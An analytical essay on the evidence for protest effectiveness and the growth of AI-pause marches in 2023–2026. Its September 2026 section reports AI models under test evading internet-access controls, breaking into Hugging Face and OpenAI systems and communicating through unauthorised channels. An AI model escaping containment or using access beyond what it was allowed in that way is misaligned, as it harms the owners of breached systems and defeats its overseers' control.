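On 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns were due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people went to rallies of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending. The Republicans won the House of Representatives the next year. A county with many angry conservatives will hold a large rally and vote Republican whether or not the rally persuades anybody, so the win alone doesn't show that the rallies helped, even if the party did best where the crowds were biggest.

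Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter*, avoided this problem by using the weather, since fewer people go to a rally in the rain. Places that are usually wet in April may have different politics from dry ones, so the researchers compared counties with about the same usual chance of rain, where rain on the Wednesday of the rallies was a matter of luck. At least a tenth of an inch fell in 588 of the 2,758 counties, and these had voted much like the dry ones in 2006 and 2008. If the dry counties then became more Republican than the rainy ones, the likely reason is that more of their people had gone to a rally.

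Rain cut the share of a county's population that protested by 0.082 percentage points, about half of the average protest turnout, and the share that voted Republican in 2010 by 1.04 points. Dividing 1.04 by 0.082 gives between 12 and 13 extra Republican votes for each extra protester. The margin of error is wide, from about 4 votes to about 21, but even 4 is more than the protester's own vote. The number of Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies seem to have brought out people who would otherwise have stayed at home.

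The protests also shifted votes in Congress. In 2010 the American Conservative Union scored representatives on 24 votes, and those whose districts had stayed dry took the conservative side on about one more vote than the rest. This effect was, if anything, larger in 2010 than in 2009, which is hard to reconcile with da Rui and Fournes's view of a march as a show of numbers. Politicians can't learn what voters want from a crowd that is small because of rain, and they should have corrected any mistake it caused as polls and letters came in.

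Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered more because people met there. Counties that stayed dry on the day of the first rallies had 13 per cent more local Tea Party organisers a year later, and their 2010 rallies were about twice as large. Eighteen months after the first rallies, people in dry districts were about 6 percentage points more likely to support the movement strongly, compared with an average of 12 per cent. Other researchers interviewed activists and found that the founders of local groups had often first met at a protest. If AI protest works in this way, organisers should care less about the headcount in news reports than about how many marchers come to a meeting the following month.

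The method gives the effect of an extra protester only if rain affected later votes solely through the number of protesters. But rain also makes a rally unpleasant for the people who do come, and it may put off reporters. Local newspapers in rainy areas printed about one article fewer on the Tea Party that week, a drop of 20 to 25 per cent. The researchers acknowledge this problem, which means the figure of 12 votes could be too high even if the rallies as a whole had a real effect. They have a stronger answer to the objection that their result was due to chance. When they repeated the analysis with rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008, no date produced a combined effect as large.

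The Tea Party also had advantages that AI protesters lack. It held rallies in 542 counties on the same day, with an average of 815 people at each. Anyone it won over could vote for a Republican the next year, while someone persuaded by a PauseAI march has no obvious party to vote for.

### Riots, sit-ins and the white vote

The political scientist Omar Wasow also used rain, in a study of Black-led protest in the 1960s and early 1970s that Stanford Social Innovation Review summarised. He first compared each American county with itself across the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, which removes the influence of any county characteristic that stayed the same. He counted a county as exposed to protest if one with at least ten participants (or, in some of the data, ten arrests) took place within 100 miles in the previous two years. In counties that were at least 90 per cent white,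 nearby nonviolent protest raised the vote for the Democrats, by then the party of civil rights, by about 1.6 percentage points, while violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

After Martin Luther King was assassinated on 4 April 1968, there were 137 violent protests, and rain kept some would-be rioters indoors. Wasow used rain in the same way as the Tea Party researchers and estimated that violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share in nearby white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points that November. Rain in the days before the assassination, or later in April when the riots were nearly over, made no detectable difference to the vote, as one would expect if the riots were responsible. However, simpler comparisons of exposed and unexposed counties gave a drop of only 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Wasow then simulated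 the 1968 election 10,000 times without the riots, assuming that they had reduced the Democratic vote share by about two points. The Democrat Hubert Humphrey beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of the simulations.

Wasow thinks news coverage produced the effect. Newspapers tended to write about nonviolent protest in terms of rights and violent protest in terms of disorder, even after he accounted for police violence. Protest could also draw public attention to an issue quickly. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly. A movement that gets a similar surge of attention may have only months to use it.

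The finding that nonviolent protest helped is less secure than the finding that riots hurt, because it doesn't come from a natural experiment based on rainfall. Organisers chose where and when to march, and may have picked places where white opinion was already moving. The political scientist Ryan Enos warns in Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the results to the present, because racial tension in the 1960s was near its peak for the century and the riots were far more destructive than recent ones.

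Wasow counted a protest as violent if at least thirty people took part and there were injuries or property damage. Blocking an office door, as Stop AI does, has more in common with the civil rights sit-ins. But the sit-ins and marches owed much of their effect to how their opponents behaved. Civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers in front of the cameras. If an AI company waits calmly for the police to lead protesters away, there is much less for photographers to capture.

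### Disruption and the radical flank

Experiments on disruptive tactics give different results depending on whether researchers ask about the disruptive group or about more moderate groups in the same movement.

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments with 3,399 participants, according to Psyciencia. Participants read about movements, including animal rights, anti-abortion and anti-Trump groups, that used either milder tactics or more extreme ones, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less if its tactics were more extreme. In five, they also became less supportive of the cause, largely regardless of their politics or prior views on the issue. They judged the tactics immoral, felt less connected to the protesters, and stopped seeing them as people like themselves.

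Extreme tactics are good at getting attention and putting pressure on institutions, but they can also reduce public support. Activists may not notice this dilemma. An earlier version of the paper, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, reports that activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they believed these would win the public over.

Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, objects that the experiments show every participant a protest, whereas in real life most people never hear about a quiet one. A blockade could win over a smaller share of its viewers than a march and still gain more supporters, because many more people see it. This is true only if the average viewer ends up at least slightly more favourable than before. Suppose a march reaches 100,000 people and wins over 2 per cent of them, or 2,000 supporters. A blockade that reaches 5 million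 and wins over a net 0.1 per cent gains 5,000. If it instead puts off a net 0.1 per cent, it loses 5,000. Comparing extreme protest with milder protest doesn't show whether the extreme protest gains or loses supporters overall.

Two of the same researchers, Willer and Feinberg, later studied the radical flank effect with Brent Simpson. In two online experiments published in 2022, 2,772 participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, and some also read about a more radical group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group was identical each time, but people supported it more if they had also read about a group with radical tactics, because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. On this evidence, Stop AI would help PauseAI by chaining doors, but not just by demanding the destruction of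 existing models.

Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. The polling company YouGov questioned a representative sample of 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group that was not involved in the blockade, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

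This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the survey had no comparison group of people who weren't exposed to the blockade. A United Nations climate summit took place at the same time, so anyone who followed the news more closely that week would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the climate. Ozden, who criticised the activist's dilemma experiments, also co-wrote the study. Still, the survey gives no sign that a very unpopular blockade damaged the more moderate group. *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (DeWeerdt, 2025) describes a newer study with a similar pattern, in which extreme climate protests made people dislike the group responsible but may have made them more concerned about climate change.

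These results are compatible because disruption can hurt the group that does it and still help a moderate group with the same cause, provided people know the moderate group exists and can tell the two apart. Most people in Britain had heard of Friends of the Earth long before Just Stop Oil began its blockades. PauseAI is much less well known, so people annoyed by a blockade over AI may not know of a group that seems more reasonable, and may think less of everyone who worries about AI, as Leicht fears.

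Feinberg and his co-authors have suggested that a little-known movement might start with more extreme tactics and become more moderate once it has people's attention. That was a better argument for AI blockades in 2024 than it is now, because obscurity has not been AI safety's main problem since the autumn of 2026.

### The 3.5 per cent figure

Activists often quote a rule that no government can withstand a campaign in which 3.5 per cent of the population takes part. It comes from work by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who collected 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that 53 per cent of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26 per cent of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that every campaign in the data that involved at least 3.5 per cent of the population at its peak had succeeded, but after a closer look reported two exceptions,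 in Brunei and Bahrain.

Britain has about 69 million people, so 3.5 per cent would be about 2.4 million. That is roughly 8,000 times the peak attendance at the London march of February 2026.

Even if PauseAI could find 2.4 million people, it could conclude very little from reaching that figure, because the campaigns in the data were trying to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence. A dictator falls when soldiers refuse to shoot and officials stop turning up to work, and a huge crowd makes both more likely because it contains so many of their relatives and friends. An elected government that rejects a treaty on AI doesn't depend on protesters in that way, and can wait for the next election while they march. In February 2003, between 750,000 people (the police estimate) and 2 million (the organisers' estimate) marched in London against the coming invasion of Iraq,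 and Britain joined the invasion a month later.

The 3.5 per cent figure also has a problem of cause and effect, which the Tea Party study avoided by using rainfall. People join a revolution when it looks likely to win, so some of the largest crowds were large because the government was already collapsing. The figure is also a poor target because it describes only a handful of cases, and most successful nonviolent campaigns never reached it. Campaigns for a particular policy in a democracy can win with far fewer people, as happened with genetically modified crops.

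### Technologies that protesters helped to restrain

In *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* (2023), Charlie Harrison examined the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops as a precedent for pausing AI. Harrison, who had joined AI protests himself, spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six historians. He chose GM crops because large companies expected to make a lot of money from them and because no disaster had shown them to be dangerous.

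In the mid-1980s most Europeans didn't know what GM technology was, and until 1990 Europe had essentially no rules on it. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved. Supermarkets took GM ingredients out of their products, and from 1999 to 2002 Europe approved no new GM crops. The effect persisted in 2018, when European farmers were growing GM crops on less than 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

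Harrison found no protests of tens of thousands of people in the campaign against genetically modified crops. Small groups took over the headquarters of the seed company Monsanto dressed as superheroes, undressed at the World Food Summit and blocked ships. Some destroyed fields of test crops to make experiments expensive. This didn't require publicity, so they often did it in secret. Security for one British wheat trial cost an extra £180,000, and the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Harrison doesn't recommend the equivalent for AI, sabotaging the supply of chips. He expects it would drive away supporters and lead to a harsh government response that few people would object to.

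Circumstances helped the protesters a lot. The mad cow disease crisis broke in March 1996, the same month the first GM crops arrived, and news of Dolly the cloned sheep followed in February 1997. Newspapers became much more hostile to GM food after these events, though neither had anything to do with whether it was safe. Activists had been organising since the 1980s and were ready to take advantage. Sympathetic Green parties were in government in some countries, and any national government could ban a crop without waiting for the others.

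In a companion essay, *Efficacy of AI Activism*, Harrison (2023) estimated how much protest had contributed to restraint of other technologies. He was answering Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, who had argued that useful technologies always spread in the end. Harrison replied that even a delay could matter a great deal with AI. His figures are the chance of an outcome with the protests minus its chance without them, in percentage points.

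| Outcome | How much protest raised its chances, by Harrison's estimate |
|---|---|
| Stricter British emissions policy in 2019 | 40 to 70 points |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard test of spraying particles to reflect sunlight | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's halt to new GM crops in the late 1990s | 30 to 50 |
| President Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze | 20 to 40 |
| The nuclear treaties that followed | 5 to 15 |
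| Germany's exit from nuclear power | 10 to 30 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British project similar to SCoPEx | 10 to 30 |
| National bans on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer | 5 to 25 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1 to 10 |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1 to 15 |

These are one person's judgements after two to five hours of reading on each case, so they deserve only limited weight. They also cover only cases in which somebody did restrain the technology, and without the protests that failed, nobody can use them to work out how often protest succeeds. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI activism have we ever said no*, the discussion-forum version of the same essay, pointed out a bias in the other direction, which is that once a technology has been stopped, people tend to assume it was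 never going to work and forget the protest.

Another reader noticed that Harrison had at first treated each outcome as certain once the protests had happened, which made protest look more effective than it was, and Harrison changed the definition. A third thought the comparison with AI was wrong because, in his view, no earlier industry could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and policymakers see AI as something like the railways, which no country could do without. Harrison answered that the stakes in nuclear power were also large, and that the German government reversed a 2010 law letting reactors run for longer even though it was worth about €73 billion to the energy companies. However, the reversal came after the Fukushima accident.

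Harrison's comparison of the AI and biotechnology lobbies is now out of date. In 2023 he thought AI companies were spending no more on lobbying than the biotechnology industry had, and he put American biotechnology lobbying at over $140 million between 1998 and 2003. By 2026 Build American AI alone reportedly had that much in funding.

In other respects, conditions have improved for the protesters. Harrison's main reason for pessimism was that no politicians in power supported a pause. Sanders and Casar now do, but they are far from controlling Congress, whereas the Greens who opposed GM crops sat in cabinets. Harrison also thought that protesters needed a "trigger event", a shocking incident that makes a problem vivid. He suggested that a strike by AI safety researchers might be one, and Coxon's resignation was close to that.

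### What is different about AI

AI protesters cannot show the public a victim of extinction, as civil rights marchers could show people the police had beaten. Harrison thinks they make this worse with slogans such as "10% chance of extinction is too high", which describe a risk without blaming anyone. He would rather they talked about injustice, for example that a few chief executives admit the danger and carry on without asking anybody else. He points to the dispute over SCoPEx, where the risk was also uncertain and in the future, but which journalists covered widely as Indigenous people against a rich American university with money from Bill Gates. His advice is plausible and has a long history in the sociology of protest, but it is hard to reconcile with PauseAI's rule against attacking people's character.

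Other harms from AI do have victims who can speak for themselves. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* describes people carrying a book called *Don't Steal This Book* around the London Book Fair, as part of a campaign by authors against the use of their work to train AI. Waging Nonviolence (2025) proposes connecting such people, and people the police have wrongly arrested because of biased algorithms, with the insiders who warn of extinction. It argues that such a movement could grow very quickly, since one teenager with a placard was enough to start the school climate strikes. But people remember that teenager because her movement grew, and nobody has counted the similar protests that didn't grow.

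Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest, has begun testing which of these concerns move people. Transformer saw some of its research in early 2026 and reported that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. PauseAI's organising director, Irina Tavera, spoke about such weapons at the London march. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk experimental message testing*, budgets for experiments in Britain and the United States with about 1,600 participants, split into eight groups of at most 200. With groups of that size, two messages can differ by nearly ten percentage points on a yes-or-no question by chance alone. If the finding about weapons comes from an experiment like this, a small lead over the other issues could be due to chance.

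The most persuasive issue may also not be the one that leads people to support a pause. Harrison notes that stopping work on frontier AI would not stop the development of autonomous weapons.

AI also differs from GM food in that people use it and many like it. GM food was slightly cheaper to produce but offered shoppers little else, so they lost almost nothing by refusing it. People accepted the same science when it produced medicines. Harrison replies that a pause would leave existing AI products alone, and that in one YouGov poll the people who used AI most were also the most worried about it. This addresses the risk that users will feel something is being taken from them, but a pause would still delay the future medicines and higher wages that companies can promise.

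The small number of frontier AI companies helps protesters in some ways. They know where to protest, and public pressure on a few firms has worked before. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone video, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But giving up that one contract did not threaten Google's main business. Supermarkets gave up GM ingredients because shoppers could easily buy something else. Boycotting AI is much harder because it is part of so many other products and is often free. Harrison also doubts that lost sales would worry companies that are willing to lose money for years to build more powerful systems. Unlike campaigners against Monsanto, who had no allies inside the company, AI protesters have the sympathy of some of the staff these companies depend on, and Harrison warns that disruption could alienate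 them.

International rivalry is probably the largest difference. France could keep a GM crop out of its fields by banning it alone, but a country that bans the training of frontier models may only move the work elsewhere, as Belrose warned. When Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, downloads of software for getting round the block rose by 400 per cent. The nuclear cases show that protest can still have an effect despite rivalry. In 1989 a movement led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the Soviet authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned that year in Kazakhstan, and the test site closed two years later. Kazakhstan had given up its nuclear weapons by 1995, but much of the credit for that belongs to American diplomats, experts and money.

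Harrison thinks protest has less influence when several governments have to agree. He gives it 20 to 40 points for Reagan's change of direction but 5 to 15 for the treaties. For CFCs, he gives it up to 25 points for national bans but no more than 10 for the tougher international rules. PauseAI is asking for an international agreement, which is the kind of outcome protest has influenced least by his estimates.

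## Marches since 2023 and the surge of September 2026

Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, recalls in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that only he and the organiser, Alistair Stewart, attended the group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. In November 2026 the group marched to Downing Street with a crowd that some reports put at about 1,000. The marches have clearly grown, but nobody can say exactly how fast, because organisers supplied most of the attendance figures. The cause of the surge in interest in September 2026 is also uncertain, because several possible causes occurred within a few days of each other.

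### Who came and who counted

PauseAI had spread widely enough by May 2024 to hold protests in thirteen countries, but turnout in London was still very low in early 2025. About 20 people met in Parliament Square on 9 February 2025, according to Valentine Jones in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. Miller calls that protest an anomaly because he was busy and put much less work into it than into others. When he began spending most of his time on PauseAI UK, around the spring of 2025, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people.

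That summer the group held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* reported that one of the protesters had flown in from Philadelphia. PauseAI had just held its first conference in London, for about 60 volunteers from around the world. PauseAI UK likes to hold a conference and a protest close together, because people sign up more readily for an event with speakers, and organisers can then invite them to the protest. As a result, some of the few dozen people at a London protest may not have been Londoners.

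PauseAI (2026) put the march through King's Cross on 28 February 2026 at more than 300 people. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* reported an organisers' estimate of up to 500, which came from PauseAI's partner, Pull the Plug. Miller says he doesn't fully trust either number, because people joined and left along the route and this was the group's first protest too big for anyone to see the whole crowd at once. PauseAI usually reports the most people present at one time, so a count of everyone who joined at some point would be higher. On the day, Miller told the press that every protest the group held was bigger than the last, but the one in February 2025 was not.

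Google DeepMind responded to local coverage of the march with a statement, which the Islington Tribune printed in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*. The company said it was committed to developing AI safely and kept improving how it tests its models and reports on them. It did not publicly support a pause, which PauseAI had asked it to do.

Counts in San Francisco differ even more. On 21 March 2026, Stop the AI Race marched from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) put the crowd at nearly 200, including academics and former employees of AI companies. Campbell's *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026) reported "dozens" outside Anthropic. Both could be right if people joined along the way. Either number compares well with other AI protests of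 the time. Platformer reported that 200 people had marched on Virginia's state capital against data centres in February, and that about three dozen had protested against OpenAI's deals at its headquarters in early March, at very short notice.

The group marched again on 11 July, from OpenAI to Anthropic. Sloan went because he admired the group's demand for a conditional pause, and says he would have stayed at home if the march had been against AI in general. A narrow demand puts some people off but gives others, who don't think of themselves as protesters, a reason to come. Sloan is only one person, but his account complicates the usual assumption that a march attracts the most people by welcoming every complaint. PauseAI UK says many of its members had never campaigned for anything before.

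PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street on 21 November 2026. Mills puts the crowd at around 1,000 and reports that PauseAI called the march its largest rally so far. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS, also gives about a thousand and reports that most of the marchers were young. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reporting from London, wrote "hundreds". None of the three cites a police figure or identifies who did the counting. "Hundreds" is roughly consistent with the other estimates, but Anadolu used the same word for the February march, so its report can't show whether the crowd had grown.

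Anadolu Agency's Albanian service interviewed three of the marchers, aged 24, 33 and 60, in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*. All three talked about human extinction or loss of control. Chris, the 33-year-old, admitted that it sounded like science fiction, and distinguished this danger from cybersecurity, which he also thought was important. The three sound very different from the mixture of marchers in King's Cross nine months earlier, though three people chosen by a reporter can't represent a crowd.

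That mixture was back on 5 December, when Pull the Plug held its March Against the Machines over nearly the same route. Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* in the left-wing paper Socialist Worker, describes people with local complaints. A group of 35 had come by coach from north Devon to oppose a data centre near Great Torrington, where a farmer and councillor worried about its water use after a summer of drought. Another speaker was fighting a data centre planned for Brick Lane in east London, and a student spoke about graduating into a weak job market. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invited people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs, and didn't mention extinction. PauseAI and Pull the Plug had held a joint march in February, but by the winter each could bring hundreds of people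 to Downing Street without the other as co-organiser.

| Date | Place | Size | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google DeepMind, London | 2 | Miller, one of the two, in Foot |
| 9 February 2025 | Parliament Square, London | About 20 | Valentine Jones |
| 28 February 2026 | King's Cross, London | More than 300, or up to 500 | PauseAI; organisers, in Platformer |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | "Dozens", or nearly 200 | Campbell; Tech Newsday |
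| 21 November 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | "Hundreds", or about 1,000 | Anadolu Ajansı; Mills and CiudadCCS |
| 5 December 2026 | BBC to Downing Street, London | "Hundreds" | Murden and Mills |

### Doubling every seven months

After the February march, PauseAI UK said attendance at its protests had been doubling about every seven months. It also described a future in which the doubling continued, an AI catastrophe alarmed the public, and a million people marched on Westminster, forcing the prime minister to open talks on a global pause.

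The November march is a first test of the growth claim. It came 266 days, or about 8.7 months, after the February one. A crowd that doubles every seven months would grow in that time by a factor of 2^(8.7/7), or nearly 2.4. The November crowd of 1,000 was well above the predicted size of about 710 if 300 people marched in February, but below the predicted 1,190 or so if 500 did.

A third starting point, 150, or half of February's 300, may be fairer than either. PauseAI UK reported that it and Pull the Plug had turned out in equal numbers in February, while PauseAI marched alone in November. From 150, attendance would have grown to only about 360 by November. Miller thinks 150 is somewhat too low, since many people came for both groups. The table below shows how long attendance would have taken to double from each starting point, using 600 as an example of what "hundreds" might mean.

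| PauseAI's crowd in February | Predicted for 21 November | Doubling time if 1,000 came | Doubling time if 600 came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | About 360 | 3.2 months | 4.4 months |
| 300 | About 710 | 5.0 months | 8.7 months |
| 500 | About 1,190 | 8.7 months | 33 months |

So the same two marches are compatible with explosive growth and with hardly any. The earlier figures don't narrow this down. Attendance rose from about 20 in February 2025 to about 300 a year later, doubling roughly every three months, but the rate is that high only because the series starts from a protest that Miller had neglected. He accepts that nobody should treat the seven months as a precise number, but he stands by his claim that the protests are growing and that the growth is speeding up.

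The cause of the growth matters more than its exact rate, because it determines whether the growth can continue. PauseAI UK thinks advances in AI are driving it. The group argues that people need different amounts of evidence before they start to worry about superhuman AI, that these thresholds form a bell curve, and that more people pass theirs as AI improves. It therefore sees its main job as giving people who are already worried something to do, rather than persuading the public.

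This is a reasonable model, but it doesn't predict steady doubling. On a bell curve, the number of worried people rises by a smaller and smaller percentage as more are convinced, unless the evidence keeps arriving faster. Miller's explanation for the poor turnout in February 2025 also points to a different cause. He said attendance always closely tracks how much work organisers put in. As the protests grew, he began organising most of the time, and the group gained a deputy director and several committed volunteers. If their work brought the crowds, growth will slow when PauseAI UK can't add more staff, however quickly AI improves.

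Even if the number of marchers kept doubling every seven months, growing from 300 to a million would take 11.7 doublings, or almost seven years, until the end of 2032. Starting from 1,000 in November 2026 brings the date forward by only about three months. Many people in the movement expect superintelligence well before then.

PauseAI UK was counting on a catastrophe to bring in most of the million. A reader of its plan put the chance of the whole scenario at half a per cent by multiplying three guesses: one in two that the doubling would continue, one in ten that the right kind of catastrophe would happen, and one in ten that the government would respond as hoped. Miller objected that the last two are connected, since a government is much more likely to act after a catastrophe, and he put the chance of the catastrophe at 30 per cent. With the reader's figure for the doubling and an even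 chance of a government response after a catastrophe, the total would be 7.5 per cent. Nobody has good evidence for any of these inputs. In September 2026 the public did get a sudden fright about AI, though a much milder one than PauseAI UK had in mind.

### September 2026

The story starts in July, when some models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anadolu Agency reports that the AI agents (models acting on their own over many steps) also communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems during three of its tests, which staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

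According to Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Anthropic's explanation then changed. In July the company mostly blamed the way people had set up the tests. In the second week of September, after finding a fourth incident, it put more of the blame on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, which it said had led them to use the access the setup had left open. That same week, OpenAI's head of research, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay about his worries for humanity.

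Jacob Coxon posted his resignation thread on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could "kill us all by the end of the decade", and that neither company was behaving responsibly. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, counted more than 150 million views two days later. Johnston's figure for about two weeks was 173 million, so at least 87 per cent of those views came in the first two days. A view on X means only that the post appeared on a screen, and one person can account for several, but very few political messages spread so far.

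Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment science at Anthropic, which means trying to make models do what people want, then replied in public that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and he kept his job. It is much harder for a company to dismiss a senior current employee as disgruntled or badly informed than someone who has left.

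Coxon gave interviews the same day, and major news organisations covered the story. The singer Sheryl Crow told her followers on Instagram to take him seriously. Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, saw his warning reach a group chat of reporters who don't write about technology. One of them asked her what they were supposed to do about the apocalypse. She thinks Coxon's may have been the first AI warning to reach the mainstream.

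The two men's claims soon merged. Foot reported warnings of a 10 per cent chance of extinction by the end of the decade, but Coxon had given that date without a probability, and Hubinger's 10 per cent was for the next ten years. If that risk were spread evenly over the ten years, which Hubinger may well not believe, it would be less than 5 per cent by the end of 2030. The combined version was easy to remember and more alarming than what either man had written.

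PauseAI UK protested at the gates of Downing Street the following week, on Tuesday 15 September according to Foot and on Wednesday 16 September according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). At the protest, Miller said that a 10 per cent chance of extinction was "somewhat optimistic" if nobody paused, but that he expected humanity to survive because it would see the danger and stop. Foot wrote, without giving a source, that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in recent days. Signing up could mean anything from joining a local group to leaving an email address.

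On Friday 18 September a march in San Francisco demanded an emergency response to the AI race. Eastman, who thought the panic was manufactured, called the marchers a "small but vocal" group and also mocked protests in Poland and at OpenAI's Bellevue office. The next day, Anadolu Agency's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi* reported that a member of Pull the Plug had interrupted a London panel on AI. According to the article, she shouted that people were frightened to hear of a 10 per cent chance that AI would destroy everyone within ten years, then went on to talk about data centres and drought. She was citing Hubinger's estimate, and did so more accurately than some of the press had, although her group usually campaigns about present harms.

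### What brought people in

September 2026 is a poor natural experiment on how to get the public interested in AI risk. The Tea Party study could compare counties where it rained with counties where it didn't. Coxon's thread reached nearly everyone who follows the news, so there is no similar group of people who missed it. It also came in the same week as Pachocki's essay and Anthropic's new disclosure, which makes their effects hard to separate. The main evidence about what caused what is therefore the order of events.

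The order of events supports the view that insiders got the message across in a way marches could not. Marches had been going on for three years and the Hugging Face breach was two months old, but Miller dates the change to Coxon. "Suddenly the message clicks," he told Foot. Miller had every reason to credit his own group's work, so his testimony is fairly strong. Only an employee can tell the public what people inside the companies believe. Coxon also gave up his job to do so, which made him harder to dismiss than someone who had spent an afternoon at a march.

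Coxon wasn't the first insider to leave with a warning, but nothing like this had followed when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. Forlini suggests the response was different in 2026 because the hacking incidents had given people a concrete example of AI doing things that would be crimes if a person did them. She adds that the public was already anxious about jobs and data centres, and gives some of the credit to Coxon's confidence and Hubinger's quick agreement.

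The incidents alone didn't produce the surge, or it would have come in July, but they may have been necessary for it. They also contributed through Coxon, who told *Wired* that the Hugging Face breach was one of the things that had spurred him to speak out. Most likely, the incidents made the warning believable, and people learned from the warning what the incidents might mean. If so, a resignation after a quiet summer would have had much less effect, and so would another breach that nobody inside the company was willing to interpret.

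Campaigners make a different claim, that the movement was ready to take in recruits when they came. PauseAI UK had said months earlier that events would make people concerned and that its job was to make use of that concern. September fits that description well, and the group deserves credit for saying so in advance. The group could also answer the question Forlini's friend had asked. Someone frightened by Coxon's thread could find an organisation with a demand, a protest to go to and other frightened people to meet, as da Rui and Fournes had hoped.

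Tens of thousands of sign-ups means at least 20,000, so if the November crowd was 1,000, at most one new recruit in twenty came, even if every marcher was a new recruit. Some recruits lived too far from London, and many were probably willing to do other things, so this doesn't measure how many remained active. But the march came ten and a half weeks after Coxon's thread, and most of the online attention had gone in two days. In February, PauseAI UK had about 100 volunteers who would fairly reliably turn up when asked, and about 20 who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, too few to easily telephone 20,000 people.

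Even a turnout of 1,000 was only about 290 more than the seven-month trend predicts from a start of 300. If 500 people came in February, the surge didn't lift the November march above the trend. The surge may have sustained growth that would otherwise have slowed, but two marches aren't enough evidence to tell.

PauseAI UK could settle some of this with information it presumably already has. Daily sign-ups from July to September would show whether the breach brought in anyone before Coxon wrote his thread. Asking new members why they joined would also help, though people are sometimes wrong about their own reasons. The best evidence would come from comparing countries that had active chapters in September with similar countries that had none, since Coxon's warning reached both. If public concern lasted longer or politicians heard from more constituents in the countries with chapters, that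 would be a good argument for organising early.

The marches may also have helped by supplying images for news coverage, an effect that attendance figures don't measure. Scientific American illustrated Hall's article about Coxon with a photograph from a July march in San Francisco, in which four people hold a banner reading "Stop the AI Race". A resignation offers little to photograph, and the picture from two months earlier showed readers who came to read about an alarming post on X that people were also organising about the issue.

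### Doubts about the warnings

Foot found sceptics who thought the warnings were marketing or a move in the rivalry between the United States and China. Miller said he understood why people might suspect a "bizarre marketing stunt", but that many of the world's leading scientists agreed with Coxon. The marketing theory fits Coxon especially badly, because he accused the companies he was supposedly advertising of gambling with people's lives.

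Forlini's better objection was that Coxon accused his employers of recklessness but produced no documents and named no project that anyone could shut down, no leader who should resign and no law that he wanted. Forlini expected a warning like this to cause more anxiety than change. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting". Part of his accusation was about how companies were already behaving, and evidence of that should exist, so saying that the danger lies in the future doesn't fully answer the objection. The lack of evidence from him limits what a regulator can do with his statement, though it doesn't make the risk smaller.

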